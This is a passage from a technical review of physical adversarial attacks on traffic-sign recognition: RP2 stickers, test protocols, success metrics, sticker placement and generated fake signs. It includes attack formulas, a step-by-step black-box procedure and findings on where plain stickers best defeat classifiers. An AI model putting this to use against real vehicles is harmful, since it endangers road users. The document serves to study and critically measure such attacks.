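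RP2's best-known stickers are black and white, which avoids much of the colour problem. The attacker then prints the computed pattern at full size, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign. To position the 2018 stickers, Eykholt and colleagues printed an entire life-size stop sign, cut out the two patterned bars and used the rest of the sheet as a stencil. The RP2 formula assumes that the stickers end up exactly where the mask put them. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) drops this assumption and shifts the pattern by up to 5 pixels in each direction during optimisation.

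### The complete formula

With all the terms in place, RP2 looks for

$$\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\operatorname{argmin}_\delta$ | the $\delta$ that makes the whole expression smallest |
| $\delta$ | the pattern, as a change to each pixel |
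| $M_x$ | the mask, 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere |
| $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ | the size of the change, with $p$ = 1 to find positions and $p$ = 2 for the final pattern |
| $\lambda$ | the weight on that size |
| NPS | the penalty on unprintable colours |
| $X^V$ | the range of views, both photographed and simulated |
| $x_i$ | one view from that range |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | the average over the views |
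| $T_i$ | the alignment function, which fits the pattern to the sign in view $i$ |
| $f_\theta$ | the network, with weights $\theta$ |
| $y^{*}$ | the label the attacker wants |
| $J$ | the loss, which is small when the network's output is close to $y^{*}$ |

Only $\delta$ changes during the optimisation. Attacks on detectors keep the same structure but use a different $J$.

### Smoother patterns for longer distances

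When Eykholt and colleagues applied RP2 to a detector, the size penalty $\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p$ gave them very pixelated patterns, which worked less well as the camera moved away. They replaced it with total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(M_x\cdot\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\big|(M_x\cdot\delta)_{i+1,j}-(M_x\cdot\delta)_{i,j}\big|+\big|(M_x\cdot\delta)_{i,j+1}-(M_x\cdot\delta)_{i,j}\big|.$$

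Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel. Compare two rows of eight pixels, 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1. Both contain four ones, so their $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms are identical, and the old penalty is the same for both. Total variation is 7 for the first row and 1 for the second. At twice the distance, each camera pixel covers two printed pixels. The first row becomes 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5, a flat grey, while the second becomes 0 0 1 1 and keeps its full contrast.

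Shrestha and colleagues calculate how much detail a camera loses. If a pattern has $R$ dots across a width of $s$ metres, and one camera pixel covers $g$ metres of the surface, then each pixel spans

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

dots. For a pattern with 256 dots across a 75 cm sign that is 20 pixels wide in the image, $g$ is 3.75 cm and $\rho$ is 12.8, so every pixel averages over a block about 13 dots wide. They use this figure to blur the pattern during the optimisation, which keeps it from relying on detail that the camera cannot record. Total variation only makes such detail more expensive.

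Eykholt and colleagues observed the longer range in early trials but gave no figures. Yuan and Zhang measured the effect of total variation and found small gains near the best viewing distance but little change in the overall range of views where a patch worked. This may be because their patches also used EOT. Averaging over distances already favours broad shapes over fine detail, as it does with the dots and bars, so a smoothness penalty has less effect.

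### What the formula leaves out

RP2 can prepare a pattern only for conditions that appear in the views of the sign used to compute it. Eykholt and colleagues say an attack may have to survive weather, or debris on the sign or camera, but the formula has no term for either.

Motion blur is also missing. A car at 50 km/h moves 14 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If the sign is 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side, each point in the image smears across about 4 cm of the sign's surface, which would wipe out fine texture but not a sticker 20 cm wide. Later attacks add blur to the simulated views. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) does so to imitate camera shake, and *The Fluorescent Veil* blurs in various directions. Yuan and Zhang found that blur alone contributes almost nothing, but they didn't test motion blur, so simulating it may still help.

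Cameras also adjust their exposure, so a sign against a low sun can come out too dark and a sign in headlights too bright. The near-infrared attack allows for slight over- and underexposure by changing the brightness of the image. This is still too simple at night, because a sign's retroreflective face sends headlight beams back to the car and ordinary paper doesn't. The sign therefore brightens much more than the sticker, which changes the contrast the attacker computed.

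*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* found that strong reflections could cover the pattern even on altered signs made to the production specifications for real ones, including the material. At night, its untargeted attack fell below 60% success at 15 to 20 m in roughly head-on views, and its targeted attack almost failed within 10 m. Signs designed to make the detector report a speed limit that wasn't there, however, worked best at night, at 10 to 20 m.

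Weather is harder to simulate than brightness. *The Fluorescent Veil* uses photographs of signs in sun, cloud and rain to set its range of brightness. This range accounts for the dimness of a rainy day, but not for drops on the lens or snow on the sign.

The formula also assumes that the print does not change over time. Sunlight fades ink, and wet paper wrinkles and peels. Athalye and colleagues' wide allowance for colour error might absorb some fading, but they chose it to cover the inconsistencies of a 3D printer and did not test the turtle after long exposure to weather.

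## How distance, angle and drive-by tests are run and scored

Researchers had no standard way to test a printed attack when Eykholt and colleagues published RP2 in 2017, so the team proposed a two-stage test. A camera photographs the sign from fixed positions in the stationary test, then films it from an approaching car in the drive-by test. Both stages focus on distance and angle, which change fastest during an approach, and neither controls the light.

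### The two stages

The stationary test uses 15 positions:

| Distance | Angles away from head-on |
|---|---|
| 5 ft (1.5 m) | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| 10 ft (3 m) | 0°, 15°, 30° |
| 15 ft (4.6 m) | 0°, 15° |
| 20 ft (6.1 m) | 0°, 15° |
| 25, 30 and 40 ft (7.6, 9.1 and 12.2 m) | 0° |

The wide angles simulate the view from a car that is turning, changing lanes or following a bend. Ten of the 15 positions are within 15 feet of the sign.

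Each of the 15 positions is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the choice of positions affects the score. One set of graffiti-style stickers produced the target label at ten positions, or 66.7%. Four of the five failures were at 5 feet, where a car is already passing the sign. The stickers worked at all seven positions at 15 feet or more, so they would have scored much higher on a grid with fewer close-up positions.

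For the drive-by test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign and stopped after passing it. The track was straight and the speed varied between 0 and 20 mph (32 km/h). They filmed a clean sign and an altered one in separate runs and scored every tenth frame, because a car's computer would probably not classify every frame. Scoring every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

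At a steady 20 mph this approach takes about 8.5 seconds, so a phone recording 30 frames a second would yield about 26 scored frames. About five-sixths of them would come from farther away than any of the stationary positions. If the car slows down, though, more frames come from the distances where it slows, so those distances count more in the per-frame success rate.

### Why the clean sign has to be readable

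For a targeted attack, Eykholt and colleagues calculate the success rate as

$$\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(A(c^{d,g}))=y^{*}\ \text{and}\ f_\theta(c^{d,g})=y\}}{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(c^{d,g})=y\}}.$$

$C$ is the set of clean photographs, $c^{d,g}$ is the one taken at distance $d$ and angle $g$, and $A(c^{d,g})$ is the photograph of the altered sign from the same position. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it doesn't. The denominator counts the positions where the network reads the clean sign correctly, and the numerator counts how many of those also produce the target label $y^{*}$ for the altered sign. For an untargeted attack, any label other than the correct label $y$ counts as a success.

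Without the condition that the clean sign is recognized correctly, errors caused by distance, glare or a weak network would count as successful attacks. The condition made no difference to RP2's results on LISA-CNN, which classified the clean sign correctly every time. It matters much more for hiding attacks, because every detector misses signs that are far enough away.

Measurements by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, show how large the effect can be. They filmed a clean stop sign and one with reproduced RP2 stickers from a road, then ran YOLO v2 on at least 400 frames for each stretch of the approach. The table converts their detection rates into misses:

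| Distance | Clean sign missed | Stickered sign missed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | +41.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | +10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | −4.9 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | −3.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| 25–45 m (four stretches) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average of all nine stretches | 66.4% | 71.2% | +4.8 |

The paper reports an overall average success rate of 71.2% for the stickers, but a sign with nothing on it would have scored 66.4% by the same measure. Leaving out the five stretches where YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign lowers the stickers' score to about 35%. That score still counts misses between 10 and 20 m as successes, though they happened just as often without the stickers.

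The cut-off distance also affects the average success rate. In their 2024 tests, Wang and colleagues list the same success rates for these stickers but stop at 30 m, which gives an average of 56.8%.

Yuan and Zhang use the difference in the last column as a score called attack gain. This score is easier to apply to video than the RP2 formula because two drives never produce matching pairs of frames.

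When Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 to detectors in 2018, they dropped the correction and divided the number of frames without a detected stop sign by the total number of frames. This probably had little effect on the scores, because they started filming only 30 feet (9 m) away, and YOLO v2 detected the clean sign in every frame at that range in the 2023 measurements.

### Distance bins, weather and background

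A single average also doesn't show the distances and angles at which an attack works. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, split the range from 5 to 25 m into four 5-metre bins and filmed each at 0°, 30°, 45° and 60°. They did this in both sunny and cloudy weather, at the same time of day.

Their hiding attack on the detector YOLO v3 worked in 89% of frames at 20–25 m but 70% at 10–15 m, averaged over the angles. It also worked better at 60° than head-on. Their appearing attack showed the opposite pattern, and in sunshine it weakened quickly beyond 15 m, which they attributed to reflections. Adding distant frames to a test therefore tends to raise the success rate of a hiding attack and lower that of an appearing attack.

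The surroundings changed the attack's success rate about as much as distance did. With the sign on a pole, the hiding attack succeeded in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. Without the pole, the outdoor figure rose to 76.6%. Zhao and colleagues think detectors learn what normally surrounds a stop sign, so a bare sign in a room is easier to hide. This is a reason to distrust high laboratory scores, including those for signs pinned to a wall.

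They also drove past the sign at 6 and 30 km/h, once along a straight road and once turning left at a crossroads. The hiding attack succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames, with little difference between the two speeds.

### The test conditions side by side

| Test | Distance | Angle or route | Speed | Camera | Clean-sign correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017, stationary | 1.5–12 m | 0–60° | still | not specified | yes |
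| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017, drive-by | from 76 m | straight track | 0–32 km/h | phone | yes |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | from 9 m | head-on | not specified | not specified | no |
| Zhao and colleagues, bins | 5–25 m | 0–60° | not specified | two phones | no |
| Zhao and colleagues, driving | from 25 m | roadside and crossroads | 6 and 30 km/h | phone | no |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 4–45 m | roadside | 40–56 km/h, simulated | phone | no, but clean rates given |
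| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | from about 50 m | roadside | 8 km/h | the car's own | cars recognised every clean sign |
| Yuan and Zhang, printed patches | under 1 m to over 3 m | 0° to over 45° | still | not specified | no |

Three well-known results for stickers on stop signs can't be used to rank the attacks because they were measured differently. The 84.8% from a 2017 drive-by test is the share of sampled frames (every tenth, starting from 76 m) in which a classifier gave one particular wrong label. The 63.5% from a 2018 outdoor test and the 72% from Zhao and colleagues' test at 30 km/h on a straight road are shares of all frames in which a detector missed the sign, starting from 9 m and 25 m respectively.

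The same stickers can score very differently under different test protocols. The 2023 team got a 61% success rate when they copied the 2018 set-up, close to the original 63.5%. When they filmed from the driving lane with the sign at the roadside, the rate was only 10% at 5–10 m. The distance ranges in the two tests don't match exactly, but earlier tests had mostly moved the camera straight at the sign, which a car doesn't do.

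### Cameras, crops and repeats

Most of these tests used phone cameras, and only the 2024 tests used the cameras that carmakers install. A phone usually has a narrower field of view than a car's forward camera, so the sign covers more pixels at the same distance. Its software also sharpens and brightens the picture differently.

Classifier tests also need a person or a program to crop the sign out of each image. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand in 2017, to match the images they had used to compute the stickers. With semi-random crops that kept most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate of their abstract-art stickers fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The untargeted rates, which count any wrong label, were still 90% and 100%, so careful cropping mostly helped the stickers produce the chosen label.

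Frames from one drive share the same light, print and route, so hundreds of them do not count as hundreds of independent trials. The 2017 drive-by test used two recordings per sign. In 2024, Wang and colleagues made three runs per sign with each car, and report that earlier tests on commercial cars had made only one. An attack that works on half of all drives has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three runs. Wang and colleagues kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux (units of brightness), and testing 14 signs took over two hours per car. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely by then.

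Every real drive was done at low speed. At 8 km/h a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with under four seconds at 30 mph (48 km/h). Low speed reduces motion blur in the camera's view of the pattern, which should help the attack, but it also gives the car far more chances to recognise the sign.

### Voting over frames

Eykholt and colleagues assume in both papers that a car acts on the majority of its readings, so an attack that causes misreadings in most frames should succeed overall. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) makes the same assumption but predicts that the car would be safe, because correct readings from other distances would outnumber the wrong ones.

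A per-frame success rate can't show whether a system would recognize a stop sign, because the order of the readings matters. Suppose a car reads the sign 33 times and gets it right five times, so the attack scores 84.8%. A system that votes on the last five readings never gets a correct majority if the five correct ones are spread evenly, but it reads "stop" if they come in a row. A system that remembers signs may need even fewer correct readings, and Wang and colleagues proposed separate scores in 2024 to account for that memory.

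Zhao and colleagues tried to capture consecutive failures by reporting the best success rate in any 100 frames in a row, about 3.3 seconds of video. This raised the outdoor scores of three sticker designs against YOLO v3 from between 53% and 76.5% to 93% or more. But the camera approached the sign slowly, taking 604 to 963 frames to travel 24 m, so 100 frames covered only about 2.5 to 4 m. At 30 km/h, their whole 25 m drive would take three seconds, which is shorter than the 100-frame window.

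### Which distances matter for stopping

A car braking at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. The 2023 simulations used 6 m/s² for maximum braking and 3.4 m/s² for safe braking, which gives:

| Speed | Maximum braking | Safe braking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 7 m | 12 m |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 36 m |

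If a driver has to notice a warning first, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds another 20 m at 30 mph.

At 30 mph, all 15 of RP2's stationary positions are too close for the car to stop before the sign, even with maximum braking. The 2018 detector videos start too late for a car at 25 mph to stop in time. A hiding attack has to work earlier, between the point where the network would first detect a clean sign and the point where the car must brake. For YOLO v2 at 25 mph, that range is roughly 20 m to 10 m from the sign. The RP2 stickers made no difference in that range in the 2023 test.

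Close range matters more for other attacks. A false stop sign that appears 10 m ahead could make a car brake suddenly. A late reading of a speed limit sign is still useful, because the limit applies only from the sign onwards. In the 2024 tests, the cars that supported speed limit signs displayed the new limit only after passing the sign.

### The missing control sticker

Comparing an altered sign with a clean one shows that the sticker caused the error, but not that its computed pattern did. Zhao and colleagues' stickers cover 20% to 25% of the sign, and any sticker that size hides some of the sign's information. The obvious control is a sticker with the same shape, size, position and colours but a random pattern. None of the tests in the comparison table includes one.

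The gap is less serious for targeted attacks, since a random sticker is unlikely to produce "Speed Limit 45" repeatedly. The gap could change the conclusion for hiding attacks and untargeted errors.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which is about hiding people from detectors, shows that the effect of a random patch depends on the network. In its digital tests, each detector scored 100 on clean images. With YOLO v2, random noise lowered the score to 92 and a standard optimised patch lowered it to 25. With DETR, a newer type of detector, noise lowered the score to 78 and the optimised patch lowered it to 51, so noise alone accounted for nearly half of the drop.

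The same paper describes a physical protocol that would suit signs well. A screen on a life-size cardboard figure shows each patch in turn, as well as random noise and a blank image, so that position, size and lighting stay fixed. The camera films from distances of 2 to 9 m and at angles of up to 45° to either side. Because a screen avoids the problems of printing, printed stickers would still need their own test.

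Recent work on driving also uses control patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes grey, white and random-noise patches in its digital tests. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), random patches caused some detection errors in a simulator, and adversarial patches caused more.

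### Simulators and reconstructed scenes

Simulators allow tests at speeds that would be dangerous on a road. In 2023, Wang and colleagues fed their measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking, and ran the car ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. None of the existing attacks they tested made the car run the stop sign. The method may underestimate the attacks because the simulation dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses probably occur in consecutive frames, and a tracker discards a sign only after several misses in a row.

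*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) places patches in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and scores the driving itself with the simulator's standard measures, such as lane infractions and how much of the route the car completes. The patches are meant to disrupt steering and speed rather than sign reading, but a stop-sign test could count missed stops in the same way.

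Simulated streets may not resemble any real site. *AdvScene* avoids this problem by reconstructing real scenes. Yuan and Zhang checked the reconstructions against photographs of printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs, with about 305 photographs of each object. The patches' overall success rate was 45.3% in the photographs and 46.0% in the reconstructions, but the rates are this close partly because the reconstructions overestimated success beyond 3 m and underestimated it in some closer views. Yuan and Zhang therefore base their main conclusions on near and medium distances, but a car has to recognise a stop sign from much farther away.

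## Posters, graffiti and small stickers compared

The 2017 experiments used RP2 to make both posters and stickers, so they give a rough idea of how much less effective an attack becomes when it covers less of the sign. For the "subtle poster", Eykholt and colleagues printed a life-size stop sign with faint changes across its whole face. For the graffiti attack, they put stickers shaped like the words LOVE and HATE on a real stop sign, and for the abstract-art attack they used black and white stickers without words. They also printed a right-turn warning sign with a slightly faded arrow, aiming to make the network classify the sign as a stop sign.

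| Form | Network | Wanted label | Stationary positions | Drive-by frames | Confidence in wanted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% | 57–93% |
| LOVE/HATE graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not reported | 25–70% |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% | 37–79% |
| Right-turn sign, faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% | not reported | 13–52% |
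| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% | 55–99% |

The last column covers only the stationary positions where the attack worked.

The poster and the art stickers both had a 100% success rate against LISA-CNN in the stationary test, but the network's average confidence in "Speed Limit 45" was higher for the poster (81%) than for the art stickers (62%). For the art stickers seen from 5 feet away and 45 degrees off centre, its confidence was 37% in "Speed Limit 45" and 31% in "Stop". Such narrow margins may explain why the art stickers' success rate fell to 84.8% in the drive-by test while the poster's stayed at 100%.

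If a system ignored every reading below 50% confidence, the poster would still succeed at all 15 positions. The art stickers would drop from 15 positions to 11, the graffiti from 10 to 8, and the right-turn sign from 11 to 1. LISA-CNN also misclassified the right-turn sign at the four positions outside the original 11, but as "Added Lane" or "Yield".

The graffiti mostly failed at 5 feet, where it produced the target label from only one of five angles, with 25% confidence. LISA-CNN classified the sign as "Stop" in four of the graffiti's five failures overall and as "Yield" in the other. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that "region mismatches" may be the cause but do not elaborate. They report no drive-by test for the graffiti, although this design most resembles real vandalism.

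GTSRB-CNN was generally more confident, including when the attack failed. From 15 feet, it classified the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 80" with 98% confidence head-on, but as "Stop" with 90% confidence from 15 degrees to the side. High confidence in the wrong label therefore doesn't mean the label will stay the same when the camera moves.

RP2 also worked on Inception-v3, a general-purpose classifier much larger than the two sign networks. One sticker made the classifier label a microwave "phone" from 9 of 10 positions, and another made it label a coffee mug "cash machine" from 10 of 14.

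### What loose crops change

When looser crops replaced the hand-made ones, the art stickers' targeted success fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, probably because even a small change in the crop moves the stickers. A crop 10% wider than the sign shrinks the sign from 32 pixels to 29 in the network's input and shifts a sticker near the edge inwards by one or two pixels. RP2 includes random crops among its simulated views, but evidently not enough to keep the label stable.

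GTSRB-CNN mislabeled every loose crop, whereas with careful crops it had labeled the sign "Stop" at two of the 15 positions. So the looser crops weakened the targeted attack and also made the network less accurate. Eykholt and colleagues don't report how the networks classified a clean sign with the same loose crops, so bad cropping may have caused some of the errors.

In a car, a detector would crop the images, so the hand-cropped scores are best read as upper limits for a targeted attack on such a system.

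### Choosing the stickers' shape automatically

A bigger sticker generally makes a stronger attack. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 2,000 ordinary photographs, using patterns that imitate natural textures such as stains and snow. Enlarging the pattern from 40 × 40 to 120 × 120 pixels raised the success rate by up to 40%, while giving more weight to the attack at a fixed size raised it by up to 20%.

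Position and shape also matter, and RP2 left part of that choice to the attacker's judgement. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) automated the choice. Its white-box version starts with a pattern over the whole sign and repeatedly removes the parts that contribute least. Across 90 pairings of a real sign with a target label, the remaining pattern covered 8.8% of the image on average and produced the target label in 77.5% of simulated views. A square patch covering 6.9% of the image produced it in 10.2%. The team tried the square only in the four corners and the centre, so a better search might have narrowed the gap.

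Their main attack is black-box and uses only the label that the network gives each image:

1. Lay a picture of the wanted sign over the real one, covering it completely.
2. Cut out each small square of the overlay in turn, and measure how much this lowers the share of 100 simulated views in which the network gives the wanted label.
3. Remove the squares that matter least, while keeping that share at 65% or more.
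4. Adjust the colours of the remaining pieces through many small random changes, following those that raise the share.

Feng and colleagues ran this attack on all 1,806 combinations of two different GTSRB signs. The final patterns covered 16.6% of the image on average and worked in 77.8% of simulated views. Stop signs needed only 11.3% coverage. Both coverage figures are shares of the whole cropped image, so the patterns cover a somewhat larger share of the sign itself.

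Triangular signs were much harder to attack. A yield sign was never recognized as a stop sign, even with a pattern covering its whole face, presumably because an octagon doesn't fit on a triangle.

The printed stickers did better than the simulation predicted. One set, covering 8.6% of the image, made the classifier label a real stop sign "30 km/h" in 201 of 210 photographs, taken indoors and outdoors from 14 of RP2's positions. In a drive-by test, it worked in 39 of 40 frames. Stickers designed to produce the label "Pedestrians" worked in 32 of 39 frames. A detector cropped the signs in most of these images, which makes the test fairer than if they had been cropped by hand. But the classifier was a retrained version of GTSRB-CNN with the same American stop signs in its training data, so it may share that network's weaknesses.

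The attack needed about 126,000 queries for each combination. At one query a second that would take 35 hours, so an attacker would need to feed images directly into the network rather than hold signs up to a car. Removing the squares in random order halved the number of queries and barely changed the result, so the ranking in step 2 adds little. A stripped-down version needed 572 queries, but its patterns worked in only 20% of simulated views.

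### Ordinary stickers in well-chosen places

A sticker may not need a computed pattern to fool a classifier if it covers the right part of the sign. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich tested this in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, using stickers like those vandals put on signs. They trained 11 modern classifiers on GTSRB and pasted the stickers onto test images, matching each image's brightness, contrast and blur.

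The study compared three ways of placing the stickers. The first placed them at random, and the second put them on the parts of the image that most affected the network's output. The third tried every sticker in 100 random positions, kept the one that caused the largest average error, and repeated the search for the next sticker.

Randomly placed stickers did little harm, even when five of them covered up to 20% of the sign. The 100-position search worked best on all 11 networks. With this search, the "30" speed limit sign was the easiest to attack, because only the 3 distinguishes it from "20" or "80". Two or three stickers over the figures on a children-crossing sign brought accuracy close to zero.

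The team then put the stickers from the 100-position search on real signs and drove towards them from 50 m. For comparison, they also printed RP2 patterns and an "adversarial patch", an older design meant to work wherever it is placed. The table shows how often the networks still read each sign correctly:

| Sign | Clean | Ordinary stickers, well placed | RP2 | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
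| 30 km/h | 97.9% | 0.7% | 29.2% | 100% |
| Yield | 100% | 2.6% | 67.1% | 99.4% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 99.6% | 5.2% | 72.0% | 100% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 99.4% |

The ordinary stickers harmed recognition most, though they covered the least area, 18.1% of the sign compared with 19.9% for RP2 and 24.0% for the patch. From inspecting the results, Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that RP2 succeeded where it did because it covered important features, not because of its computed pattern. A blank sticker in the same shape and place as RP2's would have tested this directly.

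No attack made the networks misread the stop sign, the sign RP2 is best known for attacking. Bayzidi and colleagues attribute this to its octagonal shape, which no other sign in GTSRB shares, and to the word STOP, which spreads the sign's features across its face. Their networks were also far larger than LISA-CNN and received images of 299 by 299 pixels. But each field result is an average over only two or three networks, so other networks might misread the sign.

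Good positions also carried over between networks. Stickers chosen using only one network, ResNet18, cut average accuracy across all 11 to 30%, compared with 53% for RP2's best result. An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses could therefore do fairly well without a computer, by covering whatever distinguishes the sign from similar ones.

Other evidence suggests that the pattern matters for a targeted attack. Lengyel, Remeli and Szalay (2021), in *A collection of easily deployable adversarial traffic sign stickers*, designed 27 patches that can be applied without special precision. In their photographs, one patch made the network classify a real 30 km/h sign as "120 km/h", while a patch with a random pattern had no effect on the same kind of sign. A few photographs are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the Munich results. Getting a network to output "120" takes a more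 specific pattern than stopping it from recognizing "30", which only requires covering the 3.

### The same stickers on every sign

Etim and Szefer (2025) also used plain stickers in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looking for one position that would work on any sign. They pasted one or two black or white rectangles at the same coordinates on Street View images of signs and tried every position that fitted on all of them. The rectangles' sides ranged from 5% to 50% of the sign's size.

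The best single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sides of a square drawn around the sign, so it covered a fifth of that square. With this sticker, LISA-CNN gave wrong labels with an average confidence of over 80%. The best white sticker was smaller, at 25% by 35%, and the average confidence in the wrong labels was 42%. Larger black stickers generally worked better, but white ones became less effective beyond a certain size.

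Etim and Szefer tested only three images, one each of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, which is little evidence for calling the attack "universal". They didn't print the stickers, and they tested only LISA-CNN, which is unusually easy to fool. The network most often misclassified the altered signs as pedestrian crossing signs, regardless of the original sign, but this may be its usual output for a spoiled image.

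### Thin patches round the edge

*The Outline of Deception* instead puts a thin ring along the sign's outline and leaves the middle alone. Software finds the outline, and a neural network generates the ring in colours and textures similar to the surrounding area. The ring's width is 4% of the image, and it covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. The attack succeeds if the sign gets any wrong label.

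In digital tests on Chinese signs, the attack's peak success rate ranged from 80% to 92% across four classifiers. Wider rings worked better, but *The Outline of Deception* rejects the widest one tested because it hides too much of the sign. Printed rings worked in 78.3% of photographs against the network they targeted and in 43% to 52% against the other three.

The prints were on A4 paper and the phone was never more than 1.5 m away, which corresponds to roughly 5 m from a full-size sign. Even within that range, the success rate was falling with distance. When a sign is only 20 pixels wide in the camera's image, the ring is about one pixel wide, and its colours would blend into the sign and the background. So the edge design is less noticeable, but probably has a much shorter range as a result.

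### Patterns made with image generators

All these stickers have to override the real sign underneath. An appearing attack has no real sign to override, because its printed sheet can go on a billboard, a van or a T-shirt, and the sheet can look like almost anything. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that makes such sheets with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions.

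The attacker starts with a description such as a stop sign "with a ghost paint on it". The software generates a picture from it, places the picture in a street scene and checks how confident a detector is that the picture shows a stop sign. It then adjusts the generator's inputs, rather than individual pixels, to raise that confidence. The loss also rewards pictures that match the ghost part of the description, which helps keep the word STOP out of the result.

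Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as 60 cm square posters and filmed them from up to 30 m away. Detectors recognized the posters as the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. Fake speed limit signs worked in at least about 97% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The success rate for fake stop signs fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night.

They also showed pictures to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign of the type in question, and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life:

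| Picture | "A real sign" | "Likely in daily life" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 90% | not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues' 2019 pattern | 21% | 12% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | not reported | 14% |
| Earlier text-to-image attack, without the word STOP | 26% | 18% |
| Earlier text-to-image attack, with the word STOP | 68% | 63% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

A low score in the first column is good for the attacker, who wants the car to detect a sign where people don't see one. DiffSign did no better on this than the 2019 pattern. It looked much more ordinary, but 59% of people still thought it unlikely to appear in daily life.

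A second study, with 100 people, suggests why the attack works. Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the description of the stop sign and generated three pictures for each version. Without the word STOP, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82% of images. Without the octagonal shape, 35% of people recognised the sign and the detector reported it in 62% of images. People apparently rely most on the word, while the detector relies more on shape and colour, so an attacker can replace the word with a ghost with little effect on detection.

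### What people notice

The evidence that most sticker designs are inconspicuous is much weaker. Eykholt and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice their graffiti-like stickers. Duan and colleagues say people can hardly detect their stains on street signs, but they didn't test this on signs.

Other teams use a formula instead. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes a patch that looks like a red camellia to people and a stop sign to a detector. It scores the disguise by how much the patch differs, pixel by pixel, from a picture of the flower. *The Outline of Deception* limits the average colour difference between the ring and its surroundings to 12, although it describes differences of 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable.

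The same paper compares its ring with other attacks using structural similarity, a standard score for how closely an altered image matches the original. The adversarial patch scored highest at 0.959, compared with 0.929 for the ring. A faint digital pattern spread over the whole image scored lowest at 0.783.

People rank these attacks differently from the similarity score. Duan and colleagues asked 130 people whether altered photographs looked natural and realistic. The participants said yes for 19% of the photographs with an adversarial patch, 77% of those with a faint pattern over the main object, and 81% of those with the researchers' own camouflage. The two rankings aren't strictly comparable, because these photographs showed objects such as backpacks and mailboxes, and the faint pattern was weaker than the one in the ring comparison. Still, a small garish square gets a high similarity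 score because it leaves most pixels untouched, even though anyone can spot it.

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a method that would suit signs better. Its 126 participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, then rated how natural the image looked on a five-point scale. The short viewing time is closer to a driver's glance than an unhurried look at a photograph would be.

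The test closest to actual driving involved attacks on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) asked people whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control of the car. Faint digital patches mostly went unnoticed, but physical ones led to a takeover rate of 80%. But the question primed participants to look for something wrong, which a driver passing a stop sign with stickers usually has no reason to do.

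## The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

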